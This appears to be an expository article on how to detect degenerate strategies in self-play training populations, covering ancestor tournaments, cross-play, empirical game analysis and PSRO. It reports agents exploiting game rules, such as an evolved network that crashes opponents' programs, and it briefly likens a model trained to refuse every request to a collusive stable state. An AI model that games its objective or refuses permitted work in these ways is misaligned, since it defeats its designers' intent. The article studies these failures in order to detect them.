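# Detecting degenerate dominant strategies in populations of self-play agents

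## What makes a winning strategy degenerate

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies of itself, its own earlier versions, or related programs trained alongside it. Arthur Samuel was experimenting with it on checkers in the 1950s, as Hernandez, Denamganai and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. It has since produced strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess and poker, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Self-play is convenient because nobody has to supply an expert opponent, and the opponent improves as the program does.

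The same arrangement has a drawback, because an agent (a program that learns by acting) that has played only against others from its own training run can find ways of winning that work only against them. The agents and saved versions that a training run produces and plays against one another are its population. A degenerate strategy wins in that population for a reason other than skill at the game as the game's designers intended it. Pollack and Blair (1998) wrote in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that self-playing learners usually develop "eccentric and brittle strategies" that look clever but do badly against experts.

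### Payoffs, equilibria and dominance

Most ways of detecting such play start from a payoff matrix, a table of each agent's average result against each other agent. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rock's row is then 0 against rock, −1 against paper and +1 against scissors. When the raw data are win rates, Hernandez and colleagues subtract one half from each, so that a 60% win rate becomes +0.1 and an even match becomes 0.

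Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, since whatever one player wins the other loses. It is also symmetric: both players choose from the same strategies, and swapping seats changes nothing. (Chess becomes symmetric once every pair of players plays both colours.)

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose among the three throws at random with equal probability.

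Dominance is a much stronger property. One strategy strictly dominates another if it scores more whatever the opponent does, and weakly dominates it if it never scores less and sometimes scores more. For example, in a game where two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10, the player with the higher number might gain the difference in points and the other player lose it. Naming 10 then scores three points more than naming 7, whatever the opponent names, so 10 strictly dominates 7. By the same reasoning, 10 strictly dominates every other number.

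Whether a strategy looks dominant depends on which other strategies are in the population. If the population contains only rock and paper, paper strictly dominates rock because it scores +1 instead of 0 against rock, and 0 instead of −1 against paper. Adding scissors ends this dominance, because rock beats scissors and paper loses to it. More generally, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) points out that an agent that appears dominated may always belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

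### Transitive and cyclic play

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every agent has a single rating f and the result of agent v against agent w is the difference, f(v) − f(w). An agent that beats one opponent therefore beats every opponent with a lower rating than that one. The number-naming game is transitive, with the number itself as the rating. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others, so every agent averages zero over the field. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Real games tend to have some of both, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places them on a spectrum between the two.

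Plain self-play trains each new version only to beat the latest one. This produces general progress only if a version that beats its predecessor also beats the versions before that. That is true in a transitive game, but in rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous version each time without becoming stronger overall.

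Sources differ somewhat on which games are prone to strategy cycles. Plain self-play can cycle even in a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors. Pollack and Blair, however, thought such cycles were specific to games that are not zero-sum, and cited a result that appropriate self-play converges to optimal play in zero-sum ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the proof of convergence covers zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where both players see everything. With hidden information, as in poker or the simultaneous throws of rock-paper-scissors, self-play can oscillate and leave a policy that opponents easily exploit. A proof about an idealised procedure also doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will converge. Hernandez and colleagues tracked several widely used self-play algorithms on two test games and found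 that agents' strategies cycled.

### Why the win rate stays near 50%

An agent's win rate against a copy of itself during training doesn't reveal this, because two copies of one agent in a symmetric game always have equal expected payoffs, as *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves. Swapping the copies' seats in any possible game gives an equally likely game with the two payoffs exchanged, so both copies average the same payoff over all possible games. In a zero-sum game the two averages also add up to zero, so each must be zero, which is a 50% win rate if a draw counts as half a win.

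The payoff matrix for a whole population sums to zero however good or bad the agents are. Every pairing of A with B appears in it twice, once as A's result and once as B's, and the two entries cancel. A single agent can have a win rate well above 50%, but only if others in the population fall below 50%.

One population plays the number-naming game and climbs from all 3s to all 9s. A second plays rock-paper-scissors and cycles from all rock to all paper to all scissors and back to rock. A third always plays rock. The average win rate within each population is always 50%. Testing each generation against the previous one identifies the population that doesn't change, but it can't distinguish cycling from improvement, because the cycling population also beats its predecessor every time.

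Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network by a very simple method. They added random noise to the current champion's weights, played the mutant against the champion, and shifted the champion slightly towards the mutant if the mutant won at least three games out of four. They also tested the network against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program that had no part in training, which researchers would now call a held-out opponent. The network's win rate against PUBEVAL rose from 0% to about 33% over 20,000 generations and then began to falter. Over the same run the mutants succeeded more and more often, which would look like faster progress to someone who saw only the training games. Pollack and Blair attributed this to drift, because a mature network has many close neighbours that make nearly the same moves, and four games are too few to tell a better neighbour from a lucky one.

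Making matches lopsided to fix the uninformative win rate would be a mistake, because it would probably slow learning. When Pollack and Blair trained networks against fixed opponents, the networks learned quickly while their chance of winning was around 50% and slowly when it was much higher or lower. Self-play worked better than any of the fixed opponents they tried, apparently because it kept the matches even throughout, which is also why its win rate is a poor measure. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) points out that an individual's measured fitness, and even its rank, can also change drastically as the opponent population drifts.

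### Four kinds of failure

The clearest failure is a strategy that counters its current opponents but loses to others. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share one computer memory and each tries to be the last still running. They used a language model to evolve warriors against 294 human-written ones, with a separate run for each human opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9% on average, because each was specialized for its own opponent. Training against more opponents helps, at least with cycles. When warriors evolved against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets among the champions fell by 77%.

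A rule exploit wins through a flaw in the game as programmed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square very far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Agents in simulated hide-and-seek have similarly exploited a physics engine.

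Crashing the opponent is the goal of Core War, so a program that does it reliably is a good one. The same act can be degenerate in another contest, so whether it is degenerate must depend on what the designers wanted.

Another kind of degeneracy is a trivial or collusive equilibrium, in which both sides settle into easy play. Pollack and Blair treat training as a game, which they call the meta-game of learning, between a teacher that gains by exposing weaknesses and a student that gains by avoiding correction. In their backgammon setup, the mutant is the teacher and the champion is the student. In a game that allows draws, a champion that draws every time never has its weights changed. Where draws are impossible, the two sides can take turns throwing games, which also leaves the champion in place. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes "mediocre stable states". They are Nash equilibria of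 the training process even when the play is poor, so the collusion can last because neither side gains by departing from it, and nobody has to program it. A language model that learns in safety training to refuse every request is in a comparable state.

Backgammon seems to resist degenerate strategies that rely on draws or deliberate losses. It has no draws, and while the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, each player's chance of winning typically stays between about 15% and 85%, so a player who tries to lose may win anyway. Pollack and Blair hypothesize that this is why self-play succeeded in backgammon after disappointing in other games, but the evidence comes only from backgammon.

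Finally, a population can narrow to near copies of one agent. In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack describe players that keep playing the same kinds of games, explore a small part of what is possible, and remain vulnerable everywhere else. They class this as another form of collusion, but it deserves separate treatment because its distinguishing symptom is that the agents resemble one another, however well or badly they play.

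Convergence alone is weak evidence that a strategy is degenerate, though. Across 96 independent runs, Kumar and colleagues recorded each champion's results against 317 human-written warriors it had not trained on. From round to round, the champions' patterns of results grew more alike and the share of human-written warriors they could beat or tie rose, while their source code stayed as varied as before. Those runs seem to have been converging on something that works. Convergence would be stronger evidence of degeneracy if the population's results against outsiders stayed flat.

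The four kinds overlap, and people loosely call a strategy "dominant" whenever it takes over a population. In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent the program allows. Only a rule exploit can meet this definition. A counter-strategy by definition loses to some opponent, a collusive strategy works only while the other side cooperates, and near copies may never have met an opponent that could beat them. Even a rule exploit may not meet the definition. The five-in-a-row network depended on how its rivals stored the board, and a rival that stored only a list of occupied squares would presumably have survived the opening move.

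### Rock, paper, scissors and a crash

Adding a fourth agent, X, to rock, paper and scissors with the payoffs above shows the difference between a beatable strategy and a dominant exploit. X crashes its opponent's program, and the referee scores a crash as a loss for the program that crashed, so X gets +1 against all three. When X plays X, neither has an advantage and the payoff is 0. Each entry is the row agent's score against the column agent.

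| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **X** | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

X is only weakly dominant. It scores +1 against rock, paper and scissors, but paper also scores +1 against rock, as scissors does against paper and rock does against scissors. If a crash scored +2, X would be strictly dominant. Even at +1, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to always choose X, because any strategy that sometimes plays something else loses to X on average. The old equilibrium, which plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, now loses one point per game to X.

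Suppose one training run ends with a population made up entirely of rock and another with a population made up entirely of X. Every match within each population has a payoff of 0, so both payoff matrices contain only zeros and both win rates are 50%. Yet a paper player would beat every agent in the first population, while no strategy in the table can beat any agent in the second. The table also doesn't distinguish X from a legitimate fourth throw that beats the other three. Which measurement would expose the all-rock population, and which would expose X? One of several candidates is exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent wins from a strategy beyond the value of the game.

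## Tournaments against ancestors, from 1995

One of the oldest ways to check an agent is to have it play opponents from earlier in its own training run. Researchers developed this method in the 1990s for competitive coevolution, in which two populations, such as simulated predators and prey, evolve against each other. Each individual's fitness depends on its results against some opponents from the other population, and the fittest leave slightly mutated copies for the next generation.

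### The Red Queen effect

Fitness in such an experiment depends on the opponents. If predators and prey improve at the same rate, the predators catch as many prey as before, so both fitness curves stay flat. This is called the Red Queen effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen used the character in 1973 to explain why groups of species seem to go extinct at a constant rate, however long they have existed. When one species gains an advantage by adapting, its competitors, predators and prey can cancel it by adapting too.

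A rising curve isn't much more informative, since one side's fitness can rise when the other side gets worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless" because each generation faced different opponents.

An arms race should still be visible in contests between generations. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) starts from an argument by the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, who wrote in 1979 that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators were at catching Eocene prey. But modern predators might massacre Eocene prey. Nobody can stage that contest in nature, but in a simulation it only requires saving the old individuals.

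### Current individuals against ancestral opponents

In 1995, Cliff and Miller, who were evolving neural networks to steer pursuers and evaders, introduced a plot of contests against ancestors called CIAO, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". During the run, the experimenter saves the best individual, or champion, from each generation of both populations. Afterwards, each of population A's champions plays B's champions from its own generation and every earlier one, so A's champion from generation 5 plays B's from generations 5, 4, 3 and so on back to the start. Each result becomes one cell of a grid, with darker shading for a bigger win by A.

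Suppose the two populations play rock-paper-scissors. In each generation B switches to the throw that beats A's last one, and A then switches to the throw that beats B's new one. The results for A are:

| | B1 (rock) | B2 (scissors) | B3 (paper) | B4 (rock) | B5 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 (paper)** | win | | | | |
| **A2 (rock)** | draw | win | | | |
| **A3 (scissors)** | loss | draw | win | | |
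| **A4 (paper)** | win | loss | draw | win | |
| **A5 (rock)** | draw | win | loss | draw | win |

A beats its current opponent every time, so its fitness is perfect. But it draws with the champion from one generation back and loses to the one from two generations back. Wins, draws and losses form diagonal stripes, the pattern Cliff and Miller expected cycling to produce.

If the populations instead progressed by repeatedly outbidding each other by one in the number-naming game, B's champions would name 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and A's would name 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A's last champion would beat B's last by one point, B's second-to-last by three, and B's first by nine, so the shading would darken steadily as the opponents got older.

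The column for a single old opponent shows whether a population has forgotten how to beat it. A1 beats B1, A3 loses to it and A4 beats it again, so population A lost an ability and later rediscovered it. If the ability had never come back, the rest of the column would have stayed pale.

### The master tournament

A CIAO plot fills only half of the grid, because no champion meets opponents from later generations. In 1998, Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* filled in the other half with a "master tournament", in which the best individual of every generation plays the best opponent of every generation. Every champion faces the same opponents, so their average results can be compared across generations.

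Nolfi and Floreano used it on simulations of two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera, while the prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 time steps and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. Two populations of 100 evolved for 100 generations. Nolfi and Floreano tested each individual against the best opponents of the previous ten generations and repeated the experiment ten times.

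With perfect progress, every predator would catch all earlier prey and every prey would escape all earlier predators, dividing the grid into a black triangle and a white one. The actual grid had black and white scattered over both halves. Even in the best run, scores rose for a while and then suddenly dropped. Averaged over the ten runs, they didn't rise at all.

Nolfi and Floreano observed the robots' behavior and found a cycle of four strategies. Predators that chase their prey catch those that sit still by a wall. Prey that drive fast escape the chasers, so predators switch to waiting in one area and striking when the prey passes close by. Prey that sit still defeat the waiting predators, and then chasing works again. In the best run, the prey discovered fast driving at generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

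A master tournament can also show when a population loses a good strategy. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved block-built creatures that compete for control of a cube, and ran the tournament on every tenth champion of a 500-generation run. This reduced the matches from 250,000 to 2,500. One champion, from around generation 110, could beat every sampled opponent from the other population. Its population still replaced it with a creature that got slightly closer to the cube against the current opponent. The other population soon evolved a counter to the replacement and took the lead.

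### How the plots mislead

Real plots rarely look like the ideal ones. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress, and ten looked like tartan, with an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had the regular stripes that are supposed to identify cycling.

To find out what tartan patterns indicate, they evolved rock-paper-scissors players whose genes set the probability of each throw. In the simplest version, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and stripes appeared in the plots, especially after image processing. Irregular cycling produced tartan instead. A block of uniform shade appears whenever both champions keep the same strategy for a while, and the blocks vary in size if the strategies change at uneven intervals. Random drift between strategies can produce the same pattern, so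 a tartan plot alone isn't enough to tell whether a population is cycling or drifting.

Cartlidge and Bullock include Nolfi and Floreano among the researchers who read a tartan pattern in a plot as evidence of cycling. Nolfi and Floreano also identified the recurring strategies from the robots' behaviour, so their diagnosis doesn't rest on the plot alone. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend adding that kind of evidence, for instance by marking each generation in which a population's best player chooses paper more than 66% of the time.

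The plots also show only the champions. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, argue that this hides several kinds of failure. One is disengagement, where one side gets so far ahead that all of its opponents lose equally badly and selection no longer favors the better ones. They propose averaging the results of all individuals against all opponents. By their formulas, two populations of 100 over 100 generations would need 100 million matches for this analysis, compared with 30,000 for a champions-only one. Sampling every tenth generation reduces the full analysis to a million.

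### The hall of fame

If populations forget how to beat old opponents, an obvious remedy is to keep those opponents in training. Rosin and Belew proposed this in the 1990s as the hall of fame, which retains the best individual of every generation for later ones to play. (League training in StarCraft II also makes agents play past versions.)

Nolfi and Floreano tried a hall of fame, drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations instead of the latest ten. Master tournament scores now rose almost to the maximum over the run, and the populations refined their strategies instead of switching between them. When the best robots from both kinds of training played each other, the hall-of-fame robots tended to do better, but by less than the tournament curves suggested.

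They then gave the prey a camera as well. Ordinary coevolution now produced steady progress, and adding a hall of fame raised the master tournament scores further. Yet in direct matches, the robots evolved without a hall of fame tended to beat the ones evolved with it. Results varied a lot between runs and the pattern had exceptions, so this is weak evidence that a hall of fame does harm, but better evidence that a higher score against ancestors doesn't guarantee a better robot.

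A likely reason is that old opponents crowd out new ones. By generation 100, only about one in ten opponents drawn from the hall would come from the latest ten generations, whereas in ordinary training all opponents did. Miconi calls this "ossification" because training gradually becomes practice against a fixed set of opponents.

A short memory may avoid the problem. Miconi tested an archive of only the last 15 champions on fighting creatures, with 14 runs per method. Training against the current champion and three from the archive started more slowly than training against three current champions, but did significantly better in the long run. Its advantage over training against four current champions, the fairer comparison, was not statistically significant.

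### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi explains such results by separating three meanings of progress. All of them compare new individuals with their ancestors, but against different sets of opponents:

- **Local progress:** the new individuals do better against the current opponents.
- **Historical progress:** they do better against all the opponents that the run has produced so far.
- **Global progress:** they do better against all possible opponents.

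Selection rewards only local progress, which is progress against current opponents. A hall of fame keeps old opponents among the current ones, so selection rewards historical progress too. No procedure can enforce global progress this way, because that would require opponents nobody has discovered yet. Simione and Nolfi (2019) also warn that even prolonged progress against current competitors doesn't imply global progress.

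A run can make historical progress while getting worse globally. Suppose there are 100 possible opponents, ten of which have appeared in the run. The old champion beats five of those ten and the new one beats eight, which is historical progress. But if the old champion would beat 60 of the other 90 and the new one only 20, the new champion is much worse overall, with 28 wins to the old champion's 65.

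Sevan Ficici proved that this can happen when "better" means a higher average score, even if the run discards no information. If the standard is a Nash equilibrium instead, a displaced champion never needs to be reinstated. That guarantee requires keeping every opponent and allowing randomized strategies, and Miconi considers the approach unwieldy in practice.

Miconi compares judging an agent by its results against ancestors to testing a classifier on its own training data. A master tournament is only slightly better, because about half of each population's matches are against opponents from earlier generations, and the opponents in the other half descend from those.

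The alternative, now known as cross-play, is to take opponents from independent runs. Miconi and Channon did this with two runs of the cube game. Several champions had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run, but some of them did much worse than others once opponents from the other run were included. One population that had champions with perfect records in their own run performed poorly overall, much worse than a population that had none.

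### The 2025 comparison

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four training methods using opponents from independent runs. The predators and prey were simulated wheeled robots in an arena three metres square. A predator's score was the fraction of the 1,000-step episode that remained when it caught the prey, so a capture at step 250 scored 0.75 and no capture scored 0. The prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

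Archive is the ordinary hall of fame, with ten opponents drawn at random. Maxsolve* caps the archive at 25,000 individuals and removes those that others consistently match or outperform. In Archive*, ten separate populations fill one shared archive, which makes the opponents more varied.

The fourth method, Generalist, which Nolfi and Pagliuca credit to Simione and Nolfi, has no archive. It keeps 80 individuals on each side, copies ten of them, and trains the copies against ten opponents. Every 20 generations it tests the copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaces an existing individual only if it outperforms that individual. The method therefore discards changes that improve performance against the training opponents but reduce it against the rest.

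Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The champions from all 40 runs then played each other, with these average scores:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist was significantly better than each of the other methods on both sides. Archive* was significantly better than Archive, but Maxsolve* was not. Nolfi and Pagliuca concluded that all four methods produce global progress in the long term, but only Generalist did so in every phase of training. The other three sometimes regressed. For example, the final robots from the Archive runs did steadily better against older opponents only as far back as four tenths of the run.

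The results come from a single task, and Nolfi helped devise the winning method, so replication by other researchers on other games would be valuable. But equal computing budgets and independent opponents make this a much stronger test than a master tournament within one run.

Even the strongest method, Generalist, produced predators with weaknesses. Two of its predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 champion prey from the other methods. Another was generally effective, but one prey could make it spin harmlessly in place by moving back and forth.

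### Why beating every ancestor isn't enough

An agent can beat all of its ancestors and still lose to a strategy that never appeared in its run. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that plays paper could beat ancestors that all played rock, yet lose to scissors. Testing against opponents from other runs reduces the risk of missing such a strategy, but those opponents can share the same weaknesses. In the first robot experiment, no prey in any run had sensors at its rear left or rear right, so a predator that relied on approaching from those directions could have done well against all of them.

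A rule exploit is even harder to detect this way, because it beats the ancestors. Strategy X, which crashes its opponent's program, would win every match against earlier champions that played rock, paper or scissors. Its discovery would look like a breakthrough in skill on a master tournament grid. Opponents from independent runs wouldn't expose the exploit either if their programs crashed in the same way.

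Exposing an exploit requires changing the game itself or having a person look at how the agent wins. Miconi notes that evolving creatures quickly exploit the impossible movements that unstable physics simulations generate, and had to search for settings that kept the simulator stable. Nolfi and Floreano repeated their first experiment on physical robots and found similar overall performance, but some strategies from the simulation never appeared. They attributed this to the much greater noise in the real world, which filtered out brittle solutions.

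## Analysing a population as an estimated game, from the early 2000s

A master tournament produces a table of results. The average of an agent's row, which is the obvious summary of its performance, depends heavily on which other agents are in the table. For example, paper has a high average against fifty saved copies of rock and one of scissors, but removing 49 of the rocks drops its average to zero.

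Empirical game-theoretic analysis treats the table as a small game, with the agents as its strategies. The analyst works out which agents a player should choose when the opponent also chooses from the table, then looks for a strategy outside the table that beats that choice.

The method began with the study of auctions and markets. The earliest published example that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald found for *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024) is William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, in which he simulated bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction and looked for approximate equilibria among them. Researchers at the University of Michigan then named the method and developed it, partly by studying a series of contests between trading programs. Nobody could write a formula for the payoffs in these contests, but anyone with the simulator could estimate them by running it.

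### The procedure

1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Simulate matches between every combination of them.
3. Average the results to estimate the payoffs.
4. Solve the small game, usually for a Nash equilibrium.
5. Look for a new strategy that would gain by deviating from that equilibrium.
6. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with three bidders who compete in three auctions in a row. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the item would add to their winnings. When all three offered 0.3, each earned 51.5 on average over 10,000 simulations. A bidder who switched to 0.5 earned 44.2, and one who switched to 0.7 earned 28.9, so everyone offering 0.3 is an equilibrium of the game restricted to these three fractions. A bidder who switched to a new fraction, 0.4, earned 50.5, so the equilibrium also holds when 0.4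 is allowed. It might not hold if 0.2 were allowed, but the simulations did not include that fraction.

The simulations take most of the computation. With three players and three strategies there are 27 combinations, though symmetry reduces them to ten. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less computation than finding one. If two players have 100 strategies each, the full table has 10,000 entries, but checking a single pair of strategies requires only that pair and the 198 pairs in which one player has switched strategy.

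### Regret inside and outside the table

A player's regret is the most that player could gain by switching strategy while everyone else stays put:

regret(σ) = max over s in S of u(s, σ₋) − u(σ)

Here σ is the combination of strategies in use, σ₋ is the other players' part of it, u is the player's payoff, and S is the set of all strategies the game allows. In a symmetric zero-sum game where both sides use the same strategy, this quantity equals the strategy's exploitability.

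An analyst with only the table must take the maximum over a smaller set X, the strategies in the table. Every strategy in X is also in S, so the maximum over X can't be larger than the maximum over S, and regret within the table is a lower bound on regret in the full game. For an all-rock population, the lower bound is 0, but the true regret is at least 1 because paper would win every match.

An exact equilibrium of the table always has zero regret within the table, however high its regret in the full game. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 each earn a payoff equal to their number against any opponent, while strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. If the analyst adds the strategies in order, both players always use the newest one in equilibrium, and regret within the table is 0 at every stage. Regret in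 the full game rises from 3 to 4 to 5, and falls to 0 only when the analyst adds strategy 4.

A common workaround is to pool the strategies from several training runs and measure regret against the whole pool. The result is still only a lower bound on true regret, and it can be misleading. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) tested this approach on simplified poker, where exact best responses can be calculated. Strategies with high true regret sometimes had low regret against the pool, and ranking training methods by regret against the pool put them in the wrong order.

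### How sampling error carries over

The payoffs in the table are averages over a limited number of matches, so they are all slightly off. Suppose each is within ε of its true value and the analyst finds an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. A player thinking of switching to another strategy in the table may have underestimated the new strategy's payoff by up to ε and overestimated the current one's by up to ε. Writing û for estimated payoffs and s for the new strategy:

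true gain ≤ [û(s, σ₋) + ε] − [û(σ) − ε] ≤ 2ε

At an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain by switching strategies, according to the estimated payoffs. If every estimate is within ε of the exact payoff, a switch can gain at most 2ε in the true restricted game, which has the same strategies and exact payoffs. Game theorists call this a 2ε-equilibrium of the true restricted game. For example, if every payoff is accurate to 0.05, no switch to another strategy in the payoff table can gain more than 0.10. A strategy outside the table could still gain any amount.

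A standard formula gives the number of matches this accuracy requires. If payoffs span a range c, the table has N values to estimate, and the analyst accepts a probability δ that at least one estimate is off by more than ε, then each entry needs

m ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

matches. Ten agents in a symmetric zero-sum game have 45 pairings. With payoffs from −1 to +1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, each pairing needs about 6,000 matches, or 270,000 in total. Researchers often run far fewer. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, typically used 30 per entry, which in this ten-agent example would guarantee an accuracy of only ±0.71.

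Such guarantees are pessimistic, though. For a small auction game with 20 samples per entry, Wellman and colleagues calculated a guaranteed accuracy of about 5.6, while the true regret of the equilibrium they found was 0.01. They got a more useful estimate by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the recorded results at random with replacement, rebuilding the table, and recalculating the equilibrium's regret. Over 50 redraws, the average regret was 0.24, and 95% of the values were below 0.72. Bootstrapping measures only the noise in the existing entries, so it can't reveal a missing strategy either.

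### Double oracle and PSRO

In the early studies, people wrote the strategies by hand. Double oracle, an algorithm that McMahan, Gordon and Blum devised in 2003 for planning against an adversary, generates them automatically (see the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024). An oracle is a routine that returns a best response. Double oracle solves the game restricted to the current strategies, calculates each player's best response from the full set of strategies, adds those responses and repeats. It stops when neither player can gain by deviating, at which point the equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game it always reaches this point, but it may have to add every strategy first.

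Researchers in coevolution were working on a similar idea at the time because their populations kept losing useful strategies. In 2003, Ficici and Pollack published the "Nash memory", an archive that keeps the strategies in the equilibrium of all the strategies discovered so far.

In a large game nobody can calculate an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained approximate ones with deep reinforcement learning instead. They called the method Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. In words, it runs as follows:

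1. Give each player one agent that moves at random, and simulate matches to fill in the first payoff table.
2. From the table, calculate a mixture of agents for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each player, train a new agent against the other side's mixture. Draw an opponent from the mixture before each training game, and don't let it learn.
4. Add the new agents to the table and simulate the missing pairings.
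5. Return to step 2, until new agents stop gaining or the computing budget runs out.

Freezing the opponents turns step 3 into an ordinary single-agent learning problem, since nothing in the trainee's surroundings changes as it learns.

Step 2 can use other rules. Putting all the weight on the newest agent gives plain self-play, which therefore amounts to PSRO without any use of the table. Equal weight on every agent gives fictitious play, a method from 1951. Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that agents trained against an exact equilibrium would overfit to it, since they never meet an opponent that has zero weight. One of their alternatives guarantees every agent in the table a small minimum probability. (Later variants also reward new agents for being different from the existing ones.)

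### A run on rock, paper, scissors and X

Suppose PSRO starts with an agent that plays rock, in the game where X beats all three throws by crashing the opponent's program. The trainer doesn't discover X at first. In this table, measured gain is what the newly trained agent wins against the current equilibrium, and true regret is what the best possible response would win.

| Agents in the table | Equilibrium | New agent | Measured gain | True regret |
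|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rock | All rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None found | 0 | 1 |
| The same, after longer training | One third each | X | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | All X | None exists | 0 | 0 |

Plain self-play would go from scissors back to rock and keep cycling. PSRO has kept rock and paper, so its next opponent is the even mixture of all three throws. Rock gains nothing against that mixture, so the cycle ends. However, PSRO had to add all three throws before the cycle ended, and Lanctot and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as their example of a game in which double oracle has to add every strategy.

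An analyst who stopped at the third row would report that the run had converged to the even mixture. That mixture is the right answer for the game the designers intended, but in the game they programmed it loses every match to X. Once training finds X, the equilibrium becomes X alone.

### Reading a run

The most informative number in a run is probably the gain of each new agent against the current mixture. As it approaches zero, the trainer is running out of ways to beat the population. The gain doesn't have to fall steadily. In the four-strategy example, the best available gain rises from 3 to 5 before dropping to 0.

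The gain can also fall when the agents haven't changed. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which strategy B beats A by 0.1, C beats A by 3, and B beats C by 2. Fictitious play begins with A and adds C. Against an even mixture of the two, the best response is C again, with a gain of 1.5. Fictitious play now counts C twice, which makes the mixture one third A and two thirds C, and the best gain falls to 1.37. The population is still A and C, so the drop comes entirely from the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using a single rule for choosing the mixture when comparing training methods, even if the methods used different rules during training.

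When an old agent returns to the equilibrium, it is a sign of cyclic play. In the run above, Rock's weight goes from 1 to 0 and then to one third. In the number-naming game, by contrast, the equilibrium would always be the highest number so far, and no lower number would return. An agent's return also shows that it would have been a mistake to discard it when it looked obsolete.

The support of an equilibrium is the set of agents with positive weight. If it contains only one agent, that agent beats or ties with every agent in the table. It may be the best player, like 10 in the number-naming game, or a rule exploit, like X. Its counter may also be missing from the table, as scissors was when the table held only rock and paper. Sampling error can also produce this result. Two identical agents should score 0 against each other, but if one averages +0.04 over 100 matches by chance, an equilibrium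 of those two puts all its weight on that agent.

The gains narrow this down. If new agents keep winning by a lot and the sole survivor keeps changing, the run hasn't settled. If the same agent survives many rounds and no new agent gains against it, either it is dominant or the trainer can't find a counter to it. In the run above, X arrives after a plateau, the gain jumps from 0 to 1 and the support collapses from three agents to one, so it would be worth watching some matches at that point.

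### When the trainer is weak

All of these readings depend on step 3. A gain of zero may mean that no better strategy exists or that training failed to find one. Suppose X requires a particular sequence of ten moves, with five options at each move. A trainer that explores at random would find it about once in ten million attempts, so a run of a million games would most likely end with a measured gain of zero.

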